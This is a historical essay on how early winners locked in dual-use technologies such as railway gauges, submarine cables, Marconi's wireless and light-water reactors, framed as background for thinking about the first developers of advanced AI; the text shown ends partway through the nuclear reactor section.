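# How early winners have fixed the course of dual-use technologies, and what this implies for the first developers of advanced AI

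## What it means for an early winner to fix a technology's course

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use ordinary water to carry heat away from the reactor core. In the early years, American engineers also developed reactors cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt. The water-cooled design, known as the light-water reactor, came to the electricity industry from nuclear submarines. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development rather than to any superiority over the alternatives. If that is right, a choice that suited a navy in the 1950s still largely determines what kind of reactor a power company orders today.

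Reactors, radio, integrated circuits and encryption are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both military and civilian uses. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one too, and some writers think the stakes there are far higher. They argue that whoever first builds general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, could bring about value lock-in, a lasting reduction in the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold. How far history supports this idea depends on what happened in the earlier cases and on what it means to fix a technology's course.

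### The basic terms

An early winner is the organisation or state that first brings a technology into large-scale use. It need not be the inventor. The British engineer George Stephenson knew the track width, or gauge, of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle. The economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts that Stephenson kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America. Over half of the world's railway routes now use this gauge.

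A technological trajectory is the direction in which engineers improve a technology once they share a basic design and a set of problems. *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) applied the idea of a paradigm, from Thomas Kuhn's work on the history of science, to engineering. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) later described such a paradigm as containing a body of knowledge, common rules of thumb for doing things and improving on them, and a basic model of the product, which engineers then modify for years. Part of the knowledge is tacit, meaning skill that people and organisations have but cannot fully write down.

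A technology's trajectory is the path its improvements follow. For aircraft, one can plot it by take-off weight, speed and range. Cimoli and Dosi hold that such paths stay fairly regular even when prices change considerably, partly because each improvement creates another problem to solve. A faster machine tool, for example, needs new cutting materials, which then require changes elsewhere in the machine. Engineers also tend to search close to the techniques they already use and to build on what they have learned. An early design therefore affects which improvements engineers think to look for.

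An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the article that brought the idea to wide attention, David (1985) stressed that those events may have happened long ago and may owe a lot to chance. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that if they had won, railway gauges around the world would have developed differently, perhaps very differently.

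Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice persists because switching alone would cost each user more than staying. In the early twentieth century, British railways still hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Scott, as reported by Puffert, estimated that large modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But a railway that replaced some of the wagons would have saved little until most of the others had gone too, and the law required it either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners heavily. The wagons therefore stayed until the state nationalised both railways and mines after the Second World War. According to a page of notes entitled *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users stick with an old technology unless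 the present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching, even where everyone would be better off if all had changed.

Path dependence and lock-in often appear together, but path dependence is about how an outcome came about, while lock-in is about why it stays. Lock-in can occur without path dependence. For example, if every buyer prefers the same design at the start, that design wins whatever order they buy in, and later buyers can still be locked in to it.

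### Why a lead can grow

In most textbook markets, a lead tends to shrink. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norwegian hydroelectric power. The good sites are used first, each further dam costs more, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. With some technologies, a lead tends to grow instead, because the technology becomes more valuable to its next user as more people adopt it. This effect is called increasing returns to adoption, and it has four ordinary sources.

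Learning by using is the most familiar source of an early winner's advantage. People who operate a technology discover its faults, and manufacturers correct them in the next version. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real designs had accumulated flight time. Economies of scale also make a popular product cheaper, but while learning depends on everything that users and makers have done so far, scale depends on how much a factory makes now, because a larger output spreads the cost of plant and tooling over more units.

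The need to be compatible with other users can also fix a technology's course. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may keep to either side of the road. Drivers choose haphazardly at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, by luck or otherwise, everybody joins it, and no small reward will persuade a single driver to switch back. Railways had the same reason to copy their neighbours' gauge, and Puffert finds that new lines nearly always did so, even where their engineers would have preferred another.

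The last source is investment in matching skills and equipment. In David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Matching equipment can have the same effect. A railway's track and wheels wear out at different times, so whichever it replaces must fit the other.

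These sources differ in how easily a determined rival can overcome them. A rival with enough money can pay for its own trials and factories. Compatibility is harder to buy, because the rival has to persuade many users to switch at roughly the same time and may have to retrain them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) formally models how far chance settles the winner under such conditions.

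### What states can add

Arthur's 1983 analysis assumed that the competing technologies were open to everyone and that nobody was manipulating the contest. These assumptions do not describe how governments treat technologies that matter for war. A state can act as a sponsor, paying for a technology's adoption before ordinary buyers would choose it. Firms can be sponsors too, but states have several powers that firms lack or hold only weakly.

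Purchasing is the plainest of them, and it includes buying research. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear development, received about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. On average, around 40 per cent of the Commission's research money went to power reactors. The government also carried part of the risk of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. The study calls the value of that subsidy highly uncertain, but cites estimates that through 2005 it was worth at least as much as the Commission's total spending on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

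A sponsor of this size does not have to wait for the best design. According to Cowan, as Puffert summarises him, the United States hurried light-water reactors into civilian use because showing the world a peaceful side of nuclear technology mattered more politically than finding the most efficient reactor.

Secrecy lengthens the follower lag, the time a rival needs to match the leader's capability, but how much depends on the rival. Cimoli and Dosi point out that a weak firm may fail to match a strong one even if it has all the blueprints, because much of the knowledge is tacit, whereas a firm of similar ability can often copy quickly despite patents. If the same holds between states, keeping documents secret protects a leader least against its most threatening rivals, those of similar ability.

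Export controls that ban foreign sales slow down foreign users, but also give them a reason to support a rival design. Controls that allow the sale of only an approved version may instead spread the exporting country's standard. Treaties can turn an early lead into a legal distinction even without increasing returns. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

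Domestic regulation also affects the choice of technology, though often unintentionally. The blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* describes how American regulators wrote their licensing requirements around the light-water reactor once the industry had settled on it. A company developing a molten-salt reactor then faced at least ten years of certification and licensing before it could sell any electricity.

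### What exactly persists

The claim that an early winner "fixed" a technology can refer to at least five different things.

| What persists | What it consists of | What its loss looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A design | The basic model that engineers go on improving | New products follow another basic model |
| A standard | A shared specification that lets products or organisations work together, whether it rests on law, agreement or use | Users move to another specification |
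| A research agenda | The set of problems that a field funds, teaches and treats as worth solving | Money and students go to other problems |
| The winner's market position | Its share of sales or capacity | Rivals take the business |
| A legal or political privilege | A right or status that law or treaty gives the winner | Governments repeal it or stop honouring it |

A standard can long outlast the design that gave rise to it. The QWERTY layout was partly a remedy for jamming keys on an early typewriter. That machine soon went out of use, but the layout is still on computer keyboards. In the British coal trade, an old design stayed in service because of the wagon owners' legal privileges, and it went out of use soon after those privileges ended.

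Market position seems to be the most fragile of the five. Arthur names Google and Facebook as companies that got ahead and then locked in much of their markets, but Yahoo, AltaVista and Myspace had all attracted many users before them. Increasing returns favour whichever company is ahead when they take hold, which may well not be the first to enter the market.

A research agenda is harder to observe than a market share, and it can survive events that should change it. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on the light-water design kept engineers from developing a safer type of reactor even after severe accidents. In *Path Dependence, its critics, and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David suggested that his fellow economists' resistance to historical explanation was itself a kind of lock-in, caused by how much they had invested in what they already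 knew.

### Three questions for every case

An early winner may simply have been the first to choose a design that everyone would have chosen anyway. The best evidence of whether the outcome depended on who came first is usually what rivals were proposing at the time, as with the 5-foot-6 gauge. Another useful source of evidence is what engineers chose where the winner had no influence. If they arrived at the same design independently, the winner's identity probably mattered little.

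Early winners differ in how long their dominance lasts and what ends it. Old equipment stays in service while it is cheaper to run than to replace. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. Stephenson's gauge has outlasted every piece of railway equipment first built for it, so its persistence needs another explanation. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own broad gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. In farming, neighbours' choices tie growers to one method of pest control, but new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes ended this dependence. Spain has kept its variant gauge, even though integration with the rest of Europe has made it more costly, because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars.

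An early winner can fix a technology's course without shutting out a better alternative. David's *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* shows that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

This last question is also by far the hardest to answer, because an abandoned alternative stops improving. Light-water reactors have had decades of operation, repair and redesign, so comparing today's version with a molten-salt reactor of the 1950s is unfair to molten salt. Using enthusiasts' projections instead would unfairly favor molten salt, because few people have operated that design and most of its faults have yet to be found. *Technology lock-in accidents* calls the abandoned reactor both safer and more economical, but it also links to a critical assessment of such designs. Cowan claimed, more cautiously, that other designs might have proved superior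 with an equal amount of development, which nobody can now test.

Experts disagree about how QWERTY compares with rival keyboards, even though anyone can test two keyboards in an office. Among the estimates Puffert collects for the advantage of Dvorak, the best-known rival layout, the highest is about 10 per cent, while Dvorak's critics treat 2 to 6 per cent as the upper limit. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY was a highly efficient answer to the needs of its users. Given this disagreement, a confident verdict on a reactor that no power company ever bought should carry little weight.

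### How the cases were chosen

The cases below run from submarine telegraph cables to encryption, and then to AI. Each involves a dual-use technology with an identifiable early winner and enough of a record to answer at least some of the three questions. Historians and economists took an interest in most of them because something lasted, so the sample will make persistence look more common than it is.

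A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose early winners fixed the course of 10 technologies out of 100, and scholars wrote about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. A reader of all 17 studies would find that early winners fixed the course in nearly half of them, when the true rate was one in ten.

This problem is acute in the economic literature. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001) describes the keyboard as the paradigm case for the whole approach, yet the accuracy of the keyboard story has been in dispute since 1990. Uneventful outcomes attract far less study. North American railways had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s and moved to a common one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. The makers of compact discs agreed on a format before they began selling, so rival formats did not compete for an early lead.

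## Telegraph cables and wireless, 1850 to 1914

Before 1907, a telegram could cross an ocean only by submarine cable, and British companies owned most of the world's cable. Wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio, offered other countries a way around that network. But its early winner was another British firm, Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company. The company tried to shut out rival equipment for about ten years, until a treaty stopped it. British control of cables lasted until the 1920s, when a cheaper technology ruined the cable business.

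### Why Britain led in cables

A submarine telegraph cable had a copper core, gutta-percha insulation and an armour of iron wires. Gutta-percha is a latex from Southeast Asian trees, and much of the supply passed through the British port of Singapore. The first Atlantic cable, laid in 1858, failed after a month. A lasting one followed in 1866, and by the early 1870s cables reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America. According to Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves*, British firms built, laid and operated almost all of them.

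Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, attribute this lead to Britain's more advanced industry, its wealthier capital market, and a merchant fleet and empire that supplied customers. Müller explains in *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population* that capital mattered because a long cable cost about £2 million, most of it for copper and gutta-percha. Under an 1868 law, the British government bought out the country's inland telegraph companies. The purchase freed about £8 million for investment in submarine telegraphy, enough for four such cables.

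Cables also needed places to come ashore, and Britain's colonies provided them along the main routes, all under one government. Elsewhere, governments disliked letting a foreign state land a cable and preferred to deal with private companies, which suited the firms in London. By the 1880s, four groups of companies had divided most of the world's cable routes between them. The largest, the Eastern and Associated Telegraph Companies, owned about a third of the world's cable by 1900.

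Britain's share of world cable length was about two-thirds in 1892. By 1908 it had fallen to 56.2 per cent, against 19.5 per cent for the United States and 9.4 per cent for France, according to Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*. The decline went furthest on the North Atlantic, the busiest route, where two American companies came to own the most heavily used cables. One of them, Western Union, leased the last two British-owned cables there in 1911. Eastern remained dominant elsewhere. Rivals with enough money could evidently enter where traffic would pay for another cable.

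Britain had its industry, capital and empire before the first cable, so it would probably have led even if another country had laid a cable across the Atlantic first. Its early start mattered more for keeping competitors out later, because the established companies already had the landing rights and working agreements that a newcomer needed.

### The cable network in war

Britain's military advantage was greater than its share of cable length suggests. Many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies, and Eastern controlled both the Danish company that ran the land lines across Russia to China and the American company that ran the American cable across the Pacific. The British government could therefore read, delay or stop other countries' telegrams, and it first used this power during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. France and Germany responded by trying to build their own networks.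 Headrick calls the effort hopeless, because cables cost too much and British cable ships could cut them in wartime.

On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, the British cable ship *Alert* cut the cables connecting Germany to the United States (Ashdown, 2021, *CS Alert*). Censors had meanwhile taken up posts in cable offices from Porthcurno in Cornwall to Malta, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. In 1917 British intelligence intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German diplomatic message sent over British-controlled cables, and this helped bring the United States into the war.

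While it lasted, the war strengthened Britain's hold, but it also gave other governments a strong reason to pay for a technology that did not depend on British cables.

### Marconi's rule against rival equipment

Guglielmo Marconi drew on the work of many scientists, but he was the first to sell radio as a communications system. His early customers included the British and Italian navies, large shipping companies and Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Cables could not reach ships at sea, so he faced little competition for this business at first.

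Marconi's company refused to exchange messages with stations that used other makers' equipment. Balbi's *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy* describes how the German Kaiser's brother sailed home from the United States on a ship with a German wireless set. He could not reach either side of the Atlantic because the Marconi stations would not answer.

The company could enforce this rule because it leased its sets to shipowners and staffed them with its own operators. On land, it ran its own shore stations and signed exclusive contracts with others. Lloyd's, for example, agreed to use only Marconi equipment and not to let its stations communicate with ships that carried anything else. Shipowners therefore had good reason to choose Marconi even if a rival offered a better or cheaper set, and each additional Marconi station strengthened that reason. To compete, a rival had to build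 a chain of shore stations before its ship sets were worth much.

This was the compatibility effect described earlier, except that it came largely from contracts. Marconi told the Italian navy ministry in 1904 that communication between different companies' equipment was technically impossible. But his agreement with Italy allowed such communication in emergencies, which would have been pointless if it were impossible.

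Marconi had a better argument about costs. His company had paid for an expensive network of shore stations, and if those stations had accepted messages from rival sets, a competitor selling cheap ship sets could have used the network for nothing. He also regarded the rival systems as copies that infringed his patents. Still, the company could have addressed the cost problem by charging a fee for each message from a rival's set instead of cutting those ships off.

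### The conferences of 1903, 1906 and 1912

Germany invited eight other countries to Berlin in August 1903 to discuss common rules for wireless. It proposed that coast stations should accept messages from any ship, whatever equipment it carried. The minutes, published in English as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, record the German argument that wireless was too young for any one system to deserve preference. Germany also had its own interests in the matter, since it supported German manufacturers and did not want British control of cables to extend to radio.

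The French delegate argued for acting quickly, before regulation could hurt established businesses. "The longer one waits the greater the risk," he told the conference. The American delegates agreed that shore stations doing paid business should accept all messages.

Britain and Italy resisted. The British delegate said his government had no legal power over wireless messages sent beyond its territorial waters. He also wanted compensation for companies that had already built stations, perhaps through a higher charge on messages from ships using a different system. Luigi Solari, an Italian naval officer, proposed that all countries temporarily adopt whichever single system was then best. He denied having a fixed preference, but his criteria of range and organisation favoured Marconi, whose company, according to Balbi, was already paying him.

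The conference ended with a protocol, reproduced by Howeth (1963) in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. Seven countries supported requiring coast stations to exchange messages with all ships, but the protocol only proposed terms for a later treaty. Britain entered a general reservation. Italy objected that it could not even publish technical details of its stations, because it had promised Marconi to keep them secret.

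An act of 1904 removed the legal obstacle by giving Britain's Postmaster-General control over wireless within the United Kingdom. When the countries met again in Berlin in 1906, Britain changed its position and accepted communication between all systems, in return for a right to exempt some stations.

Twenty-seven countries signed the resulting convention, which took effect in July 1908. It required coast stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of system. A government could exempt particular coast stations only if it opened others nearby that met the public's needs. The convention still allowed inherently incompatible systems but banned devices added solely to prevent communication. Marconi Review (1928), the company's journal, described the abolition of Marconi's rule as perhaps the most striking decision reached at Berlin.

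A supplementary agreement, not the main convention, covered messages between ships. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign it, as the text in Howeth shows.

Italy signed the main convention but could not ratify it for more than four years because of a contract with Marconi. In 1903, in exchange for free use of his patents, Italy had agreed to use only his equipment for commercial services for 14 years and not to communicate commercially with other systems. After long negotiations, Marconi relaxed these terms in February 1911 so that Italy could ratify the convention and attend the next conference.

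The London convention of July 1912 also required ships to communicate with each other, whatever wireless system they used. Little of the earlier resistance remained, because Marconi had by then largely abandoned his rule.

The rule had depended heavily on which company was ahead. Refusing to communicate with rival networks helps the company with the largest network but mostly isolates a smaller company's own customers. If a German company had built the largest network first, it would have had the same incentive to refuse, and the governments at Berlin might well have taken opposite sides. The treaty removed this advantage but left Marconi's company in business. The company lost its American market only after the First World War, when General Electric and the U.S. Navy pushed it out.

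### The telegraph convention of 1865

Governments had agreed on common telegraph rules much earlier, and with far less conflict. Before 1865, differences between national systems often forced telegraph lines to stop at the border, where staff handed messages over. Twenty European countries signed a convention in Paris on 17 May 1865 and founded the International Telegraph Union, the forerunner of the International Telecommunication Union. They adopted a common Morse code, fixed opening hours for telegraph offices and chose the French franc for settling accounts. They discussed a uniform tariff but did not agree on one.

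*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) argues that the countries succeeded because they agreed on standards early, while the network was still expanding and before incompatible systems became entrenched.

Acting early probably helped, but the negotiators in 1865 also had an easier problem than those in 1903. Most of them represented governments that ran their own inland telegraphs as monopolies, so refusing foreign messages would have won those governments no customers abroad. No company had a position like Marconi's to defend. The negotiators could also build on two existing regional telegraph unions.

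The union had much less influence where private companies were strong. Its statutes prevented it from regulating them, so it could not control what the submarine cable companies charged. Members also had to control their inland telegraph lines, so Britain could join only after the purchase of 1868. The United States, which kept its private companies, stayed out until 1932.

The Berlin conferences show that governments can also impose common rules after one company has taken the lead. But this took longer, and the governments had to allow exemptions and wait for Marconi to release Italy from its contract, so the French warning about delay was at least partly right.

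### How short waves ended British control

Marconi opened the first transatlantic radio stations in 1907. They used waves kilometres long, which needed huge antennas and a lot of power. A pair of stations could cost $4 million, compared with $7 million for an Atlantic cable. But cables were more reliable, so radio took business from them only slowly.

After the First World War, cables were full and new radio stations were quicker to build. France invested heavily in radio to avoid the British cable network. The British government hesitated because it was short of money, and because Britain's success with cables had left it well supplied and apparently with less reason to invest in their replacement. By 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of high-powered long-distance radio stations and France had 3,150, while the whole British Empire had 700, hardly more than defeated Germany.

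In 1924 Marconi showed that much shorter waves could carry messages from England to Australia for most of the day. Headrick reports that a shortwave transmitter cost one-twentieth as much as a long-wave station of similar reach and used one-fiftieth of the electricity. The British Post Office's shortwave service charged fourpence a word to Australia, one-twelfth of the cable rate, and within six months it had taken 65 per cent of the cable traffic to India and Australia.

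Eastern announced that it would close down and sell its cables. The British government instead merged the country's overseas cable and radio services into a single company, later called Cable and Wireless, so that radio could subsidise the cables.

Marconi said in 1926 that he had been responsible for the adoption of long waves and that everyone had followed his mistake. If so, an early winner's choice led engineers to neglect a much better method for nearly twenty years. The loss may have been smaller than that suggests, because transmitters had improved greatly since 1907 and it is unclear how well short waves would have worked with the earlier equipment. Radio companies switched quickly once they had seen the results of using short waves. Two stations could change without waiting for the rest of the world, so the early choice of long waves did not produce lasting lock-in.

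For cables, it is harder to identify a better alternative that Britain's lead shut out, because no other technology could carry telegrams across oceans before 1907. But the companies kept prices high, and reformers argued that lower rates would have attracted many more customers. The companies replied that ordinary people had little interest in sending telegrams abroad, though they never cut prices enough to test this.

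Britain kept even little-used cables after they had lost their commercial value, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year, because enemies could listen to radio much more easily. The last of the old copper cables remained in use until the 1950s, and some of the landing points have lasted longer. A fibre-optic cable from Britain to Japan, opened in 1997, comes ashore at Porthcurno, where a censor took up his post in August 1914. Porthcurno's position near the south-western tip of England probably explains this at least as well as the earlier cables do.

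## Nuclear power reactors, 1946 to the present

Light-water reactors, which the U.S. Navy picked for its submarines around 1950, became the usual choice for power stations in the 1960s and remain so today. Radio companies, by contrast, gave up long waves soon after Marconi showed what short ones could do. Cowan attributes the reactors' dominance to the navy's head start. He also considers them inferior to some of their rivals, but that is much harder to establish.

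### How the main designs work

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases heat and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. A power station uses the heat to make steam for its turbines. Two materials in the core largely define a reactor's type. The coolant carries the heat away, and the moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors.

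Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Ordinary water slows neutrons very effectively, but it also absorbs some of them, leaving too few to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. A light-water reactor therefore needs enriched uranium, which typically contains a few per cent of uranium-235. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorbs far fewer neutrons, and graphite also absorbs few. A reactor that uses either one to slow neutrons can run on natural uranium, but it needs a larger core, and heavy water is expensive to separate from ordinary water.

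| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Original fuel | Main early sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water (the Canadian Candu) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | Britain and France |

Light-water reactors come in two versions. In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure stops the water in the core from boiling, and this hot water heats water in a separate loop to make steam for the turbines. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbines directly.

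The choice of fuel also had military consequences. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. A natural-uranium reactor does not need an enrichment plant to supply its fuel, but it can be used to make plutonium, the other main bomb material.

### Why a submarine favoured light water

In 1946 the navy put Captain Hyman Rickover to work on nuclear propulsion. A reactor needs no air, but diesel engines do, so diesel submarines had to surface regularly. The navy was also trying snorkels, which draw in air from just above the water, and engines that recycled their exhaust with stored oxygen.

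The reactor had to fit inside a submarine's narrow hull. Ordinary water slows neutrons over a short distance, so a light-water core can be small, while a gas-graphite core would have been far too big. Engineers also had long experience with pumps and pipes for hot water. The light-water design needed enriched uranium, which was expensive, but the navy could afford it, and the United States already had plants that made it for bombs.

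The main alternative for a submarine was liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but reacts violently with water. General Electric built a sodium-cooled reactor for the submarine *Seawolf*. The steam system leaked, and the navy later replaced the reactor with a pressurised water one. Rickover had settled on light water long before then and, according to Cowan, before some of the comparative studies were complete. His first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955 with a pressurised water reactor from Westinghouse.

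Light water was a good choice for a submarine, probably the best available, but the reasons for choosing it had little to do with cheap electricity. A power station on land has room for a large core, and its owner cares about the cost of each unit of electricity.

The navy's orders gave American manufacturers experience that no civilian customer could have paid for at the time. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. By then Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or started eight light-water power reactors in Europe and the United States. A third manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, had entered the business by developing a reactor for the submarine *Tullibee*.

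### From an aircraft carrier to Shippingport

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The US government then became more anxious to lead in civilian nuclear power as well, which favoured whichever reactor was closest to ready.

Rickover was by then also developing a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When the Eisenhower administration cut that project in 1953 to save money, he proposed turning it into a civilian power station. According to Cowan, Rickover would rather have kept the carrier project, but a power station would let his team continue and would teach them things they could use if the navy revived it. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to do more research before building anything, but lost the argument. The station opened in December 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

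Before Shippingport opened, the Soviet Union had connected a small graphite-moderated reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain had opened the much larger gas-graphite station at Calder Hall in October 1956. If opening the first civilian station had determined which design became dominant, most of the world's reactors might now contain graphite. American firms led in the number of reactors they had built, most of which were at sea.

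### What engineers knew in the 1950s

Nobody could confidently say which design would produce the cheapest power. Cowan reports that engineers were considering about 100 types of reactor in 1955 and still considering 12 in 1958.

Early cost estimates were little help in choosing a reactor design. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarised several American studies, which put the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour for a boiling water reactor (a mill is a tenth of a cent), 6.5 for a fast breeder reactor, which uses no moderator and makes more fuel than it consumes, and 6.8 for a pressurised water reactor. A graphite-moderated reactor cooled by sodium was the most expensive at 10.3 mills, about 60 per cent above the cheapest, but Stern warned that even this difference might be within the margin of uncertainty. Water reactors seem to have done worse in J. A. Lane's 1957 comparison of seven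 designs, though Lane assumed rather small water plants, which may have put them at an unfair disadvantage.

In 1957 the trade magazine *Nucleonics* held a debate between two supporters of natural uranium and two of enriched uranium. The natural uranium side included W. B. Lewis of Atomic Energy of Canada, which was developing heavy-water reactors, and the enriched uranium side included W. E. Shoupp of Westinghouse. At least some of these experts favored the fuel that suited the reactors their employers were building.

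This uncertainty made early experience unusually valuable. A power company that could not calculate which reactor was best could still see which had been running in submarines for years. Cowan has modelled the problem as a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who wins early on one machine may keep playing it and never learn whether another pays better.

In the 1954 figures, both types of light-water reactor were among the three designs with the lowest estimated costs, before any civilian light-water station existed. This also suggests that the navy's influence did not raise an obviously poor design above better ones.

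### How American secrecy helped create the rivals

Britain and France chose natural uranium partly because they could not get enrichment technology from the United States. The United States had worked with Britain on the wartime bomb, but a 1946 American law ended the sharing of nuclear secrets, including how to enrich uranium. A country that wanted reactors in the late 1940s without American help had to either develop enrichment itself, at great expense, or use natural uranium. Britain and France built graphite reactors, and Canada continued its wartime work with heavy water.

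American secrecy about enrichment was only part of the reason Britain and France built natural-uranium reactors with graphite moderators. Both countries also wanted plutonium for weapons, and these reactors were a proven way to make it. Calder Hall was built as much for plutonium as for electricity. Even with free access to American enrichment methods, the two governments might have built some reactors of this kind.

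By the late 1950s, American policy had reversed. In 1957 three prominent Europeans, including Louis Armand, the head of the French railways, recommended a rapid expansion of nuclear power to reduce dependence on imported oil. France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries set up the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) the following year. The only reactor technology they had of their own was French gas-graphite, and France hoped Euratom would spread it across the continent.

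In 1958 the United States offered Euratom an agreement that included enriched fuel at subsidised prices. As Cowan points out, American subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. This condition ruled out the French design in practice and helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

American secrecy had encouraged rival reactor designs, as export controls can, but cheap enriched fuel removed much of the reason to pursue them. European buyers could now run light-water reactors without building enrichment plants, though they depended on the United States for fuel.

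### The fixed-price plants

American power companies were slow to buy reactors until 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey for a fixed price. Under this kind of agreement, known as a turnkey contract, the manufacturer delivers a finished plant and pays for any overrun. General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below what the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon offered similar contracts.

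*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), written for the U.S. Department of Energy, counts 14 of these plants and finds that both manufacturers lost a lot of money on them. The two firms were in effect subsidizing their own reactors. Cowan notes that the American government was doing something similar in Europe, where public money also made light water look cheaper than it was.

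Other power companies took the low prices of the turnkey plants as evidence of what a reactor would cost, and kept ordering reactors after the manufacturers had stopped offering fixed prices. Cowan counts 13 nuclear stations that American power companies ordered between 1962 and 1965, a period known as the "bandwagon market". When the first full-scale Candu started up in 1967, ten light-water reactors were already in service.

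Orders went far beyond ten reactors. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that buyers had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial light-water plants came into operation. That is equivalent to 70 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, ordered before anyone knew what a large one cost to run. The plants on order were also much larger than any with an operating record. Cowan, citing Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian's history *Light Water*, reports that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926.

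Bupp and Derian agree with Cowan that early acceptance in the United States explains light water's dominance. But they put more weight on expectations, because many buyers relied on manufacturers' claims that the next, larger plants would be far cheaper. Those claims were badly wrong, but by the time this was clear, buyers had ordered far more light water reactors than other designs.

### Why France and Britain switched

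European companies took the rush of American orders as a sign that light-water reactors had become cheap, and American companies were encouraged when Europeans switched to them from gas-graphite reactors. Each group treated the other's choice as evidence, although neither had much experience operating large plants.

France switched to light-water reactors in 1969, the year President de Gaulle left office. Its state electricity company had come to prefer them, while its atomic energy commission had defended the French design. France then built pressurised water reactors on a scale no other European country matched. Nuclear power supplied 67.3 per cent of its electricity in 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's yearly handbook, *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025).

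Britain held out much longer. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a hotter and more efficient successor to Calder Hall that ran on slightly enriched uranium. The first station ordered, Dungeness B, did not produce electricity until 1983. In 1974 the government turned to another British design, moderated by heavy water and cooled by boiling ordinary water. Cowan quotes a 1971 official description of it as "the best of American BWR [boiling water reactor], Canadian and British technologies". Britain never built more than a 92-megawatt prototype and dropped the plan in 1978.

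It then ordered more AGRs while preparing to build a light-water station, Sizewell B, which began generating in 1995. Cowan calls the timing ironic because the AGRs had begun to work well by then and had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

The delays at Dungeness B came from Britain's trouble building the reactors it had chosen, not from lock-in. Britain had its own manufacturers, customers and fuel supply, and for most of this period its government was willing to pay for a separate design. The American lead made Britain's failures more damaging, because by the time Britain considered switching, the foreign design had decades of experience behind it, while the British one had been ordered in small numbers from several consortia.

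### How much did experience improve reactors?

Cowan's explanation depends on both a head start and engineers learning from building and running reactors. Without that learning, a rival could have caught up simply by offering a better design, so Cowan collects evidence that experience mattered.

Some of the evidence that nuclear plants improved with experience comes from statistical studies of American plants. Martin Zimmerman estimated that completing a first plant lowered the cost of future plants by 12 per cent, and that completing a second lowered it by another 4 per cent. Paul Joskow and George Rozanski found that plants became more reliable as their operators and manufacturers gained experience.

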